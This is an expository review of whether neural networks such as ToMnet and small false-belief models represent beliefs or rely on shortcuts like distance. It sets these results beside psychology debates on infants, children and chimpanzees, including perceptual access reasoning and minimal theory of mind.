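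The omniscient stage occurred because networks without hidden units relied on the object's end place, which is the right answer in 36 of the 48 patterns (the 32 watched patterns and the four unwatched ones in which the object doesn't move). But this stage depends on how often the agent is watching in the training set. When Berthiaume and colleagues used equal numbers of watched and unwatched patterns, networks without hidden units had no preference in false-belief tests, with an error of 0.25 for either search. They chose two watched patterns for every unwatched one because equal numbers didn't reproduce the children's first change. The model therefore shows that a surplus of true beliefs could produce the children's early mistake, but it isn't independent evidence that this is the cause.

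The model's results suggest an explanation for the second change that the researchers hadn't built in. An agent that wants an object has one correct place to search, but an agent that wants to avoid it can correctly choose any of the other three places, so its behaviour is harder to predict. When the researchers trained networks with only two places, so that both tasks had a single right answer, networks with one hidden unit passed both.

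### What the hidden units do

Berthiaume and colleagues analyzed five of the networks trained on approach alone. They multiplied each unit's activity by its weight to each output, which gives the unit's contribution to the prediction. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the main patterns of variation in a table of numbers. Before the networks added a hidden unit, the main component sorted the examples by the object's final location. In the network that they describe in detail, the watching unit played no noticeable part in any component. With one hidden unit, the main component separated watched from unwatched examples, and the watching unit and the hidden unit together contributed most to it. Smaller components still sorted the examples by the object's final location.

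They take this as evidence that the networks had learned a general distinction between true and false beliefs. They point out that the training didn't require this, since a network could have memorised the right answer for each pattern separately. All five networks did the same thing, which makes pure memorisation unlikely. However, the distinction coincides exactly with the ninth input unit, which the experimenters set according to whether the agent was watching. The networks only had to learn that this unit mattered and how to combine it with the others. ToMnet had no such unit and had to infer what the agent could see.

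The researchers caution that being able to tell true-belief from false-belief situations is different from understanding that others have beliefs. A child might know that people have beliefs and still assume that those beliefs are always true. Because general-purpose hidden units in the networks produced both changes, the researchers favour the theory that children improve through greater processing capacity, such as better memory or self-control, rather than through a new concept of belief.

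The result also depends on the training method. The same researchers tried backpropagation, the standard way of training neural networks, with a fixed layer of 32 hidden units for the approach task and 45 for both tasks. These networks stopped improving within the first 100 passes through the data and never consistently made either omniscient or belief-based predictions. They had plenty of hidden units, so the problem was in the learning. The researchers tried six combinations of settings, and others might have worked.

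### Why a network without hidden units must fail

The networks without hidden units failed because of a mathematical limit that more training could not have overcome. In such a network, each input adds a fixed amount to each output's score, whatever the other inputs are. Take any two places, $i$ and $j$, and let $D$ be the score for searching at $j$ minus the score for searching at $i$. For an object that starts at $s$ and ends at $e$,

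$$D(s, e, a) = c + S_s + E_e + Wa,$$

where $a$ is 1 if the agent is watching and 0 if it isn't. The numbers $S_s$, $E_e$ and $W$ are the effects of the starting place, the end place and watching, and $c$ is a constant. The network predicts a search at $j$ if $D$ is positive and at $i$ if $D$ is negative. Many networks pass their scores through a curve that squeezes them into the range from 0 to 1, but this doesn't change which of two scores is higher.

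Suppose first that the agent is watching, so that it should search where the object ends up. For a move from $i$ to $j$, the network must favour $j$, and for a move from $j$ to $i$, it must favour $i$:

$$c + S_i + E_j + W > 0, \qquad c + S_j + E_i + W < 0.$$

Changing all the signs in the second inequality turns it into $-c - S_j - E_i - W > 0$. Adding this to the first cancels both $c$ and the watching term $W$:

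$$S_i + E_j - S_j - E_i > 0.$$

Now suppose that the agent isn't watching, so that it should search where the object started. The two requirements are reversed, and $W$ drops out because $a$ is 0:

$$c + S_i + E_j < 0, \qquad c + S_j + E_i > 0.$$

Changing the signs in the second and adding gives

$$S_i + E_j - S_j - E_i < 0.$$

The watching unit can shift the network's output towards one place or the other, but it shifts it in the same direction whether the object moved from $i$ to $j$ or from $j$ to $i$. The correct answers require opposite shifts for the two moves, so the same quantity would have to be both positive and negative, and no choice of weights can get all four cases right.

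Berthiaume and colleagues reach the same conclusion by comparing the two-place task to exclusive or, a textbook problem in which the answer is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Let $x$ be 1 if the object has moved to the yellow box and 0 if it has moved to the green one, and let $n$ be 1 if the agent wasn't watching. The agent should search in yellow when exactly one of $x$ and $n$ is 1. A single hidden unit $h$ that switches on only when both are 1 solves the problem, because

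$$x + n - 2h$$

equals 1 when the agent should search in yellow and 0 when it should search in green. The step from failing to passing can thus be very small, since all that this hidden unit adds is a response to one combination of inputs.

The proof rules out any account in which the network only adds up separate associations between each input and each search. Berthiaume and colleagues also use their result against the psychologists Perner and Ruffman, who suggested in 2005 that infants pass false-belief tests by associating an agent, an object and a place, and expecting the three to occur together again. The proof counts less against that idea, because an association among three things is a combination, and hidden units can store combinations.

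It also leaves open a rule that gets all 32 patterns right: "If the agent is watching, choose the end place. Otherwise, choose the starting place." This rule refers to what the agent could see without mentioning its beliefs, and whether following it would amount to attributing a belief is disputed. The small network can't be used to decide between the two descriptions, because in its world an agent's belief depends only on where the object started, where it ended and whether the agent was watching.

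### Training an observer to output beliefs

If beliefs are useful for predicting behaviour, a network that also has to learn about beliefs might predict goals better. Bianco and Ognibene (2022), in *Robot Learning Theory of Mind through Self-Observation*, tested this with a simplified version of ToMnet. Bianco, Rigato and colleagues (2024), in *Learning mental states estimation through self-observation*, described the experiments more fully.

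The observed agent moves around an 11-by-11 board that contains its target object and three distractors. It always has full information about the walls and its own position, but it can see the target only inside a 5-by-5 window. A planning program controls the agent and stores its belief as an explicit probability for each square where the target could be.

The observer network receives the board and up to five of the agent's recent steps. One version predicts the target's position, the agent's next action and its next square. The other version is identical except that it also predicts the agent's belief. Neither version receives the belief as input.

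The belief labels come from what Bianco and Ognibene call self-observation. A robot could record its own beliefs and actions while it carries out a task, train an observer network on these records, and then use the network to predict others. This would supply belief labels outside the gridworld, where they are scarce. Rabinowitz and colleagues had suggested that people might learn from their own mental states.

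Bianco and Ognibene trained each version from 18 sets of initial weights and tested it on ten new maps. The table shows how often the networks correctly predicted the target.

| Training maps | With belief output | Without belief output | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59.26% | 61.51% | −2.25 |
| 25 | 69.45% | 67.57% | +1.87 |
| 60 | 70.49% | 69.32% | +1.17 |
| 120 | 71.47% | 70.46% | +1.00 |
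| 300 | 72.43% | 71.59% | +0.84 |

With 25 training maps, the belief output raised prediction accuracy by 1.87 percentage points. This gain is small but unlikely to be chance (p < 0.001), given that there were 18 networks of each version and those of the same version typically differed by a little over one point. The gain looks larger when measured in training data, because networks without a belief output needed more than 60 maps to do as well as those with one did with 25.

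Some situations produced much larger gains. When the agent couldn't see its target but had all three distractors in view, the belief output raised accuracy from 51.11% to 58.17% with 15 training maps. When one distractor lay in line with the target and the agent could see the target, it raised accuracy from 43.83% to 56.67% with 120 maps. The benefit is often greater while the agent is still searching, which fits the idea that information about beliefs accounts for some of the improvement. But with 300 maps, the version with the belief output did slightly worse than the version without it when the target was hidden (61.61% against 63.11%).

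Bianco and Ognibene attribute the gain to regularisation. A network that has to learn several related tasks with shared weights is less likely to memorise accidental features of a small training set. This would explain why the overall gain was largest with a moderate amount of data and shrank as the data grew. However, other extra tasks can also regularise a network. Neither paper reports a comparison with a network that had to output something other than beliefs, such as which squares the agent had seen, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from beliefs in particular.

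The size of the gain from belief labels also does not show whether a network trained only to predict behaviour comes to represent beliefs. If Rabinowitz and colleagues are right, such a network should learn the information about beliefs that it needs, and belief labels should add less as its training data grow. Bianco and Ognibene found such a decline. They would also have found it if beliefs had never mattered much for most of these predictions and the extra output trained on belief labels had helped only by preventing memorisation.

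Bianco and colleagues go further and present their results as support for the claim that infants pass false-belief tasks by attributing beliefs. They say the condition with a hidden target closely resembles such a task. But an agent that hasn't found its target doesn't yet know where it is, which is different from being wrong about where it is. Neither paper describes an object that moves while the agent isn't looking, so the experiments don't test whether the observer network would predict that the agent would return to the object's old location.

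## The view that success can come from shortcuts

Training pushes a network towards whatever improves its score. If the positions of agents and objects predict an agent's moves as accurately as the agent's beliefs would, training does not favour a network that represents those beliefs. Aru and colleagues make this point central to their criticism of research on theory of mind in neural networks, including ToMnet.

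### What training selects for

Aru and colleagues argue that no task unequivocally requires theory of mind, so researchers cannot train a network on it directly, as they can with Go. Instead, they pick tasks that seem to them to require it, usually because people solve those tasks by thinking about other minds, but a network may solve them in a simpler way.

Two of them, Aru and Vicente, had made a related point in *What deep learning can tell us about higher cognitive functions like mindreading?* (2018), which compared theory of mind with vision. Recognising objects is a fair description of what the visual system does, and researchers can easily turn it into a training objective. The purposes that theory of mind might serve, such as communication and deception, are much harder to specify as objectives.

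Children also acquire theory of mind over years of experience outside the Sally-Anne test, which samples what they have learned. ToMnet, by contrast, trained on the same kind of maze used to test it. *Spontaneous Theory of Mind for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) adds that ToMnet's training effectively tells it what to pay attention to, so that it "only knows one type of question", namely what the agent will do next. This slightly understates ToMnet's range, since it also predicts which object the agent will consume and what the agent will report, but all of these questions concern one agent in one kind of episode.

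Aru and colleagues list five kinds of task from the literature. For each, they give the solution the researchers hoped for and a simpler one that might work.

| Task | Intended solution | Possible shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| An agent avoids food that a dominant agent can see | Learn the dominant agent's perspective | Combine the two agents' positions and orientations with the food's position |
| A network watches a simulated false-belief test | Distinguish other agents' internal states and predict where they will go | Combine features such as positions and distances |
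| Two players cooperate or defect | Predict the other player's policy | Tit-for-tat: copy the other player's last move |
| Three agents must cover three landmarks | Learn which landmark each of the others intends to cover | Use the agents' starting positions |
| Hanabi, a card game in which players give each other hints | Form beliefs about the other players' beliefs | Use statistical regularities in the game |

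They explicitly claim only that the networks might have used these shortcuts, not that they did. They don't think harder tasks alone would solve the problem, and they include Hanabi because other researchers had proposed it as a good test.

ToMnet belongs in the second row, where the suggested shortcut is very vague. Its only input is positions and moves, so anything it computes, including a good representation of a belief, is some combination of them. The suggested shortcut becomes a rival explanation only if someone specifies which combination the network uses and when it would give a different answer than a belief representation would.

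Psychologists have also disputed whether chimpanzees and infants represent false beliefs or use shortcuts, and Aru and colleagues note that even adults fall back on heuristics when they are busy with another task. They conclude that we should be wary of crediting a network with theory of mind just because it passes simpler tests. This conclusion is reasonable, but it includes no estimate of how likely a shortcut is in any particular case.

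The small network that Berthiaume and colleagues analyzed gives some idea of when to expect a shortcut. It stopped relying on the object's final location because that rule kept producing errors on some of its training patterns. A shortcut lasts only as long as the training data don't contradict it, so the question for ToMnet is whether its data ever contradicted a rule based on distance.

### An agent that avoids watched food

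Aru and colleagues work out only one shortcut in detail, and it concerns a network that three of them had helped to build. *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Labash, Aru and colleagues, 2020) based the network's task on an experiment with chimpanzees. A dominant and a subordinate chimpanzee sat in facing cages with food between them. The dominant chimpanzee nearly always gets food that both can reach. But the subordinate got more of the food when an obstacle hid it from the dominant one, apparently because the subordinate took into account what its rival could see.

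In the simulated version, a subordinate agent moves around a gridworld with one piece of food and a dominant agent that stands still. The subordinate earns 1,000 points if it eats food the dominant can't see, but loses 1,000 if the dominant can see the food. It also loses 0.1 points for each step, and an episode ends after 100 steps if the food is still there. Both agents can see far across a 180-degree field of view, and the subordinate has a recurrent memory for things it no longer sees.

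The subordinate starts on one of the 11 squares along the left edge of the 11-by-11 board, facing right. The dominant and the food occupy different squares of the same 5-by-5 area, and the dominant faces one of four directions. This gives 11 × 25 × 24 × 4 = 26,400 starting arrangements.

Labash and colleagues trained four versions of an agent for 20 million steps. The agent's input was either egocentric (arranged around the agent, as in ordinary vision) or allocentric (a fixed map), and its moves were either egocentric ("forward") or allocentric ("north"). Only the agents with both egocentric input and egocentric moves learned the task well. Across all starting arrangements, they made the right choice in 93.38% of the cases where they should have eaten the food and 99.3% of the cases where they should have avoided it.

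The researchers also trained networks only to predict whether the dominant could see the food, without having to move. Networks given the fixed map were over 90% accurate after four passes through the data, while those given the egocentric input had reached only about 83% after 20. So the input that made it easier to predict what the dominant could see produced worse behaviour in the full task. The score in that task depends heavily on how easily an agent can turn its input into moves, and an agent that fails may still have the information about the dominant's view.

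Since the task contains no obstacles, one line of arithmetic tells the subordinate what the dominant can see. Let $p$ be the dominant's square, $f$ the food's square and $d$ a step in the direction that the dominant faces. Within its range, the dominant sees the food when

$$(f - p) \cdot d \geq 0,$$

which means that the food isn't behind it. If the dominant stands in column 7 and faces right, it sees food in column 9 but not in column 5. The subordinate needs the dominant's position, its orientation and the food's position, and it never has to consider how anything looks from the dominant's square.

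It is odd to call this formula a shortcut, because in this gridworld it correctly describes what the dominant can see. Any agent that solves the task perfectly must agree with it. In people, this judgement usually comes with the ability to imagine the other person's point of view, which Aru and colleagues find missing here. The formula would fail in the chimpanzee experiment, where an obstacle could hide food directly in front of the dominant animal.

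Labash and colleagues had already conceded that the dominant agent's orientation and the food's position could be enough for their agents to succeed. Psychologists call knowing what another person sees level 1 perspective taking, and knowing how it looks to that person level 2. The researchers proposed "level 0" for their agents, because the agents needed thousands of episodes of the same task, while children and chimpanzees solve level 1 tasks without training. They still described the agents' behaviour as evidence of basic perspective-taking skills. Two years later, three of the researchers used that behaviour as their main example of a possible shortcut, without any new experiment on the agents.

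Examining the agents' internal activity didn't settle the question either. The researchers trained a simple linear classifier on the activity of each layer to tell whether the dominant could see the food, and it worked reliably for three of the four versions. But "the dominant sees the food" and "the food isn't behind the dominant" are true in exactly the same arrangements, so the classifier can't distinguish between them.

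### Distance and sight in ToMnet

The rules below are reconstructed from ToMnet's published design. They extend the argument of Aru and colleagues, who don't go through ToMnet's results one by one or propose a particular distance rule for it. The rules are only possible explanations of those results.

With a single window size, the problem is the same as in the food task. Suppose a change happens $\Delta x$ columns and $\Delta y$ rows from an agent with a 5-by-5 window. Rabinowitz and colleagues describe the window as a plain square around the agent, with no mention of walls that block its view, so the agent sees the change exactly when

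$$\max(|\Delta x|, |\Delta y|) \leq 2.$$

The left-hand side measures distance, so "near" and "visible" are the same variable for these agents, and no number of extra mazes could separate them. ToMnet was not given the limit of two squares. It had to learn roughly where the limit lay from the agents' behaviour, which a defender could call an achievement. But it could have learned the limit as the distance at which objects begin to affect an agent's next move, without connecting it to sight.

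The blurred edge in ToMnet's predictions seems to fit a graded distance rule, in which a change matters less the further away it is, but a sharp rule could also produce it by measuring distance slightly differently. For example, a network might react to any change within three steps' walk, ignoring walls. By the measure in the formula above, 16 squares are at distance two, and 12 of them are within three steps. Of the 24 squares at distance three, only four are. The network would therefore react to all changes at distance one, 75% at distance two, 17% at distance three and none further out. Averaged over many mazes, this would look like a gradual decline.

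The same blur could come from an observer that represents what agents see but has learned their range imprecisely. The evidence at the edge of the window is also poor, since agents often reacted a step late to changes they could see. So the blur doesn't favour the distance rule by much.

What a network must represent to pass also depends on the scoring. The hand-built test measures the relative drop in the probability of turning back after a swap. Suppose the agent turns back with a probability of 0.80 whether or not a distant swap occurs, and a network predicts 0.30 in both cases. The predicted drop of 0% is exactly right, although the network mostly fails to predict that the agent will go back for its object. A network could get this result by giving distant objects little weight, wherever they are, without keeping any record of the old location.

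The predictions of the agent's later path raise a similar difficulty. They rule out a network that always ignores distant changes, but Rabinowitz and colleagues measured how much the predicted path changed, not where it went. An observer that represents the false belief should predict that the agent goes to the object's old location and then searches. An observer that uses distance to predict the next move and the real board to predict everything later would predict that the agent ends up at the object's new location. Both would predict a large change over the long run, so the published curves don't show which of them ToMnet resembled.

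### Why training without swaps doesn't settle it

ToMnet's success after training without swap events looks like a serious problem for the shortcut view. Shortcuts usually fail when conditions change, but ToMnet's predictions kept the right pattern even when objects that had never moved in training changed places.

However, a network trained without swaps also has less need to separate belief from reality. Every object stays where it is until the agent consumes it, so if the agent saw the blue object in column 2 earlier in the episode, the current board still shows it there. The network could therefore treat the agent's memory and the actual board as the same thing without making less accurate predictions.

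ToMnet did not predict that agents would go straight to the object's new location regardless of distance, as it would have if it had followed only the current board. It may have relied on the earlier steps, which show what the agent passed on its way. That would support the view that it tracks what the agent knows.

A network could also learn a shortcut from ordinary mazes, without ever seeing a swap. Nearby objects are better guides to an agent's next move on average, because an agent usually heads for its preferred object when that object is close but can't head for a distant one that it has never seen. A network that learned this would change its predictions a lot after near swaps and only a little after distant ones, which is the blurred pattern that ToMnet produced. Distant swaps would still have some effect because agents do go back for distant objects that they saw earlier.

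Although the swaps were new, distance and visibility were still linked exactly as before. The result shows that ToMnet didn't need examples of agents with outdated information, but not that it had learned about outdated information in particular.

### A different radius for each agent

The best evidence against a plain distance rule is that ToMnet treated agents with different fields of view differently. A rule that uses only distance has to treat them all alike, so ToMnet can't have been using one fixed radius for everyone.

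The obvious repair is to give each agent its own radius. An agent whose window is $w$ squares wide sees $r = (w-1)/2$ squares in each direction, which gives radii of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for the four window sizes. The repaired rule predicts an immediate reaction when

$$\max(|\Delta x|, |\Delta y|) \leq r.$$

This necessarily fits the pattern, because it is again the condition for seeing the change. But the network now also has to estimate $r$ from each agent's past episodes and apply the estimate in a new maze. It could be estimating either how far the agent sees or the greatest distance at which an object can draw the agent off its course, since the two are equal in these gridworlds.

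By this point, defenders of the shortcut view have conceded a good deal. A network that infers a separate range for each agent from behaviour alone already does much of what Rabinowitz and colleagues mean by an implicit grasp of what different agents can see. The results make it hard to deny that ToMnet learned something specific to each agent, but they don't show whether what it learned is about sight.

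Agents at the same distance from a swap can react differently even when they all see it. For example, agents with 3-by-3 windows react more strongly to adjacent swaps than agents with larger windows do. A network could learn a typical response curve for each kind of agent without distinguishing whether an agent sees a change from how it reacts. The curve would be high but fall off quickly with distance for small windows, and be lower but extend farther for large ones.

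*Learning Theory of Mind via Dynamic Traits Attribution* (2022) compared ToMnet with a successor, Trait-ToM, on agents with different fields of view and found that Trait-ToM's predictions were more accurate. The paper treats predicting how a swap changes long-term behaviour as a sign that a network understands false beliefs. But a better estimate of how far each agent can see would also improve the predictions, so we can't tell from the greater accuracy whether the network represents false beliefs or uses a shortcut.

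### What the belief output adds

ToMnet's belief output has to predict where an agent thinks an object is. A network can't work this out from the agent's radius alone, which only shows whether a change matters to the agent. For an object that the agent has seen, a simple rule would be enough: if the swap happened within the agent's radius, the network uses the object's position on the current board, and otherwise it keeps the old square.

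Rabinowitz and colleagues trained this output on the agents' reports, which largely follow the same rule. A network that learned that rule would score well, so the output can't show that ToMnet had learned to represent beliefs before it was given labels for them. The output is also weak evidence that the network uses beliefs to predict moves, since the belief and move outputs could draw on different information.

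However, the rule depends on the object's old square, which the current board no longer shows. To identify that square with confidence, a network has to retain it from earlier in the episode. It also has to track what was within the agent's range at each earlier step, not only how far away the swap was, to determine whether the agent ever saw the object there. An agent that never came near the blue object has no outdated information about it.

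The harder test that Nguyen and colleagues designed requires the observer to look back to the actor's last visit to each area to tell whether the actor's belief is false. A rule that uses only the current distance can't do that. A rule that tracks what the actor last saw could, but it needs a memory for each object and each agent, so it loses most of the simplicity that made the distance rule attractive.

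### A parody of passing the test

*All You Need is Sally-Anne* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025) is an April Fool's submission, according to its conclusion, so its results aren't evidence about any real system. It reports that an AI model called "ToM and GeRRI" matched three-year-olds, who often fail false-belief tests, on the Sally-Anne test and a second false-belief test, with 100 trials of each. In the second test, a child finds pencils in a Smarties box and has to say what someone who hasn't looked inside would expect.

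Alon and colleagues argue that the two tests cover only a narrow part of theory of mind, and that they may not carry over to artificial systems because psychologists designed such tests for people. They worry that language models can score well by recognising patterns, without the structured understanding that generalises. They would rather researchers tested AI systems in live social situations, where the other party responds, than with fixed stories.

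The parody combines two criticisms that need different evidence. The first, which Aru and colleagues raise, is that a model might pass a test by using a pattern. The second is that passing shows too little even if the model does it in the intended way. ToMnet could represent exactly where an agent thinks the blue object is without representing that agents can lie, pretend or hide what they feel. A broader set of tests would show how much ToMnet lacks, but not whether it used distance or belief in the gridworld.

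## The view that there are states between a shortcut and a belief concept

Debate about ToMnet is usually over whether the network represents beliefs or uses a shortcut. Psychologists had long debated infants and apes in the same terms, and some came to think these were not the only two options. In *Commentary on Butterfill and Apperly’s “How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind?”*, Zawidzki (2013) objects that most researchers credit a subject with either a full theory of mind or mere generalisations about behaviour, which he calls "a false alternative".

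The third position is that an observer can track something simpler than a belief, which still goes out of date and guides the observer's predictions. Part of its appeal comes from an argument that ordinary experiments can't separate reasoning about minds from reasoning about behaviour.

### The logical problem

Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, accept that chimpanzees probably think in abstractions. For example, a chimpanzee that sees pursed lips and bristling hair can recognise a threat display and expect a charge, without having learned each case separately. Povinelli and Vonk doubt that chimpanzees also attribute mental states.

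One of their examples is an experiment by Hare, Call and Tomasello. An experimenter hid food in one of two cups while a subordinate chimpanzee watched, and sometimes a dominant chimpanzee watched too. The subordinate went for the food more often when the dominant had not seen it hidden. In another condition, one dominant watched but a different one appeared at the door, to test whether the subordinate tracked which animal had seen what. Povinelli and Vonk reply that the subordinate could do all of this using only a generalisation about behaviour. An animal that was present and facing the food will probably go for it, and an animal that was absent probably won't.

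Their argument is general. Let $c$ stand for everything the observer can see, $f$ for the step from these cues to a mental state, and $g$ for the step from the mental state to an action. An observer that reasons about minds predicts $g(f(c))$. But the two steps together define a single rule,

$$h(c) = g(f(c)),$$

which goes directly from cues to action. An observer that has only $h$ makes the same prediction in every situation, so a new control condition merely supplies another value of $c$. "Control will chase control with no end in sight", as Povinelli and Vonk put it. Philosophers call this the logical problem.

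The formula proves that a rule without mental states always exists, but not that an animal or a network could easily learn it. Suppose a subject knows three ways others find out where food is, and four things they might do as a result. A separate rule for each pairing would take 12 links, but seven are enough if all three ways set one internal variable and all four actions depend on it. The psychologist Andrew Whiten proposed such "intervening variables" as a simple form of theory of mind, and *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors* describes his idea as the closest thing to a proposal that could settle the dispute.

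Povinelli and Vonk would not be persuaded. They say everyone agrees that chimpanzees have intervening variables, and that the question is whether these stand for mental states or for patterns of behaviour. They also think the mentalist explanation is more complicated, because an animal has to recognise a behaviour before it can infer a mental state from it, so the mentalist must credit it with both kinds of representation. They suggest that people readily see minds in chimpanzees because humans evolved a new way of interpreting behaviour that both species already produced.

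Povinelli and Vonk accept that a test could meet their objection if the subject knows only from its own experience whether an unfamiliar barrier blocks sight. *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers to infer others' visual access* reports a negative result from such a test.

Call and Tomasello (2008) concluded that chimpanzees understand goals, intentions, perception and knowledge, but they had found no evidence by then that chimpanzees understand false beliefs. They called this a "perception–goal psychology", which falls between a shortcut and a belief concept.

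### Where people last looked, and what infants remember

In 2005, Perner and Ruffman also suggested that infants might pass false-belief tests with the last-seen rule. As Perner later spelled it out, if a person looks while an object is put in one place but not while it is moved to another, they will go to the first place to get it.

*How to Make Correct Predictions in False Belief Tasks* (2018) compares the last-seen rule with simpler ones. "People look for things where they left them" gives the right answer in the false-belief task but fails if Sally watches Anne move the ball. "People look for things where they are" does the reverse. The last-seen rule gets both tasks right, even if "saw" means only that the person's eyes pointed that way. The paper therefore recommends using a set of tests that only belief reasoning could pass as a whole, instead of searching for one decisive test. This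 works only if a subject uses the same strategy throughout, because it could otherwise pass every test by switching between simpler rules.

Heyes (2014), in *False belief in infancy*, reviewed more than 20 experiments on infants and concluded that general processes of perception, attention, learning and memory could explain their results. On her account, infants look longer at colours, shapes and movements that differ from what they remember of the experiment so far, and may not be using any rule about people.

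Her first case is the Onishi and Baillargeon experiment that Berthiaume and colleagues modelled their tests on. The infants watched an agent put a toy in a green box and then reach towards that box twice more. They next saw one of four events, and finally saw the agent reach towards the green box or a yellow one.

| Event before the test | Where the agent should think the toy is | Reach that infants watched longer |
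|---|---|---|
| The yellow box moves, agent present | Green box | Towards yellow |
| The toy moves to yellow, agent absent | Green box | Towards yellow |
| The toy moves to yellow, agent present | Yellow box | Towards green |
| The toy moves to yellow, agent present, then back to green, agent absent | Yellow box | Towards green |

The usual explanation is that infants looked longer when the agent's reach didn't fit her belief. Heyes explains the same results without appealing to beliefs. All the infants had seen the agent reach towards green three times and never towards yellow, so a reach towards yellow was newer to them. Seeing the toy move to yellow made a reach in that direction less new, which accounts for the last two rows.

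Infants in the second row also saw the toy move to yellow. Heyes suggests that they remembered the move poorly because the agent returned unexpectedly right afterwards. Psychologists call this effect retroactive interference and have found it in pigeons, monkeys, and human infants and adults.

She makes a similar point about an experiment with 25-month-olds. A bell rang and the agent turned her head away while a puppet removed a ball. The infants then looked towards where the agent had last seen the ball. But the bell and the head turn may have distracted the infants too, so they may have been looking where they themselves had last noticed it.

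Heyes considers the competing explanations tied. She fitted her own to results that were already known, so they reveal a gap in the experiments but don't show that any infant was distracted. She also doubts that simplicity can decide the matter, because each explanation is simpler in some respects.

However, she thinks experiments can tell mind reading from behaviour reading, which she calls "a difficult but ultimately tractable scientific problem". One of her proposals is to show infants sequences with the same colours, shapes and movements but nothing that looks or moves like an agent. If infants respond to these sequences as they do to agents, general processes are enough to explain the results. If they respond more strongly to agents, they have a process specialised for agents, though it could still be a behaviour rule. To separate behaviour rules from beliefs, she recommends the kind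 of barrier test that Povinelli and Vonk had adapted from her earlier work.

Her criticism suggests another way for an observer network to succeed. If the network were slow to update its own record of distant objects, it would predict that an agent will return to an object's old location, even if the network represented nothing about what the agent saw.

### Not seeing, not knowing and getting it wrong

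Most children pass spoken false-belief tests by the end of preschool. In *Perceptual Access Reasoning (PAR) in Developing a Representational Theory of Mind*, Fabricius, Gonzales and colleagues (2021) argue that many of them do so without understanding beliefs. These children reason that someone who doesn't see a thing doesn't know about it, and that someone who doesn't know will get it wrong. If Sally's marble is moved to another box while she is away, they reason that she can't see it, so she doesn't know where it is and will look in the wrong box. Because there are only two boxes, the wrong one is where she left the marble, and the children pass the test.

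Unlike a behaviour rule, perceptual access reasoning involves mental states, namely seeing and knowing. But it does not specify what Sally believes. A child who reasons this way expects Sally to make a mistake but cannot work out which one.

A third, empty box should therefore expose the strategy. Belief reasoning still leads to the box where Sally left the marble, while perceptual access reasoning leaves two wrong boxes to choose from. Suppose that a share $b$ of children reason from beliefs, a share $p$ use perceptual access reasoning, and the rest point to where the marble really is. If the children who use perceptual access reasoning guess evenly, the shares that pass are

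$$\text{two boxes: } b + p, \qquad \text{three boxes: } b + \tfrac{p}{2}.$$

If 80% passed with two boxes and 55% with three, for example, half the children would be using perceptual access reasoning and only 30% would be reasoning from beliefs. (These percentages are invented.)

A true-belief task can also reveal the strategy. Suppose Sally watches the marble go into the new box, leaves and comes back. The box is closed, so she can't see the marble. A child using this strategy assumes that people lose their knowledge of a thing once they stop seeing it, so the child should predict that Sally will go to the wrong box. The table shows what each strategy predicts.

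| Strategy | False belief, two boxes | False belief, three boxes | True belief, Sally leaves and returns | Sally misses the move but someone tells her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point to the real place | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Perceptual access reasoning | Right | Right half the time, if guessing | Wrong | Wrong |
| Last-seen rule | Right | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Belief reasoning | Right | Right | Right | Right |

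Fabricius and colleagues report studies from 2003 to 2014 with 580 children aged four to seven and 14 adults. In the three-option tasks, the children's performance varied widely with small changes in procedure. Perceptual access reasoning can explain this, since a child with no reason to prefer either wrong option can be swayed by minor details. The even split in the calculation above is therefore an idealisation. Small changes should matter less to a child who has worked out where Sally thinks the marble is, though they could still affect the child's attention or memory.

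Fabricius and colleagues reanalysed published studies and found that children failed several types of true-belief task. In their own data, children found true beliefs no easier than false ones and did not distinguish agents who had a false belief from agents who had no belief. When asked to justify correct answers, the children did not mention the agent's false belief. Fabricius and colleagues conclude that most children don't understand even true beliefs until middle childhood.

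The failures on true-belief tasks are the most telling result, because a child could pass by pointing to where the object is. But a child might find such an obvious question odd and suspect a trick. Fabricius and colleagues say the findings need replication and further tests of alternative interpretations.

Perceptual access reasoning would be of little use to ToMnet, because on an 11-by-11 board, knowing only that an agent will make a mistake doesn't help much in predicting which way it will turn.

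### Minimal theory of mind

Butterfill and Apperly (2013), in *How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind*, ask what someone could represent that would let her track other people's beliefs without representing them as beliefs. They compare this with how someone with no idea of toxins can still avoid much poisonous food by rejecting whatever smells foul. She tracks toxicity, within limits, by representing odours. They ask whether belief also has "something like an odour" that someone could represent in order to track it.

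They distinguish between a theory-of-mind ability and theory-of-mind cognition. A theory-of-mind ability exists partly because it brings benefits that depend on facts about other minds. Theory-of-mind cognition requires representing mental states as such. If a gridworld agent's stored information counts as a mental state, ToMnet has a theory-of-mind ability by this definition, because training kept whatever improved its predictions of agents that act on such information. The dispute is about whether ToMnet has any theory-of-mind cognition.

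Minimal theory of mind is a modest form of cognition in which an observer represents relations between an agent, an object and a place. An agent "encounters" an object when the object comes into view, and then "registers" it at that place until encountering it somewhere else. The observer expects the agent to act as if the object were where the agent registers it. Sally still registers the marble in the basket after Anne moves it, so the observer predicts that Sally will go to the basket.

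The last-seen rule gives the same prediction, but it covers only where Sally will look. A registration is an intervening variable, so an observer could also use it to help predict other actions, such as Sally guarding the basket or pointing a friend towards it. A test that measures only where an agent goes to fetch an object can't show whether the observer is using a registration or the last-seen rule.

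Some of the evidence that people use states like these comes from studies of adults. In one study, adults were slower and less accurate at counting the dots they could see when a figure in the picture saw a different number, even though the figure was irrelevant to their task. In another, they answered unexpected questions about someone's false belief more slowly than matching questions about reality. People therefore seem to track other minds automatically in some cases and with effort in others.

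Low, Apperly and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive Architecture of Belief Reasoning in Children and Adults*, explain this with two systems. A fast system tracks registrations from infancy, and a slower, later-developing one represents beliefs. Looking often depends on the fast system and spoken answers on the slow one, which would explain why infants seem to pass tests that three-year-olds fail. Low and colleagues regard success on the spoken task from about age four as a robust sign of belief understanding, so they disagree with Fabricius and colleagues about what that success means.

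If there are two systems, they should fail in different places. Let $R(a, o, l)$ mean that agent $a$ registers object $o$ at place $l$. This is a relation to the object itself, however anyone identifies it, so

$$o = o' \;\Rightarrow\; \big(R(a, o, l) \Leftrightarrow R(a, o', l)\big).$$

This rule doesn't hold for beliefs. The morning star and the evening star are the same object, but Lucy can believe that the morning star is above the horizon without believing that the evening star is. An observer that tracks only registrations can't represent this difference.

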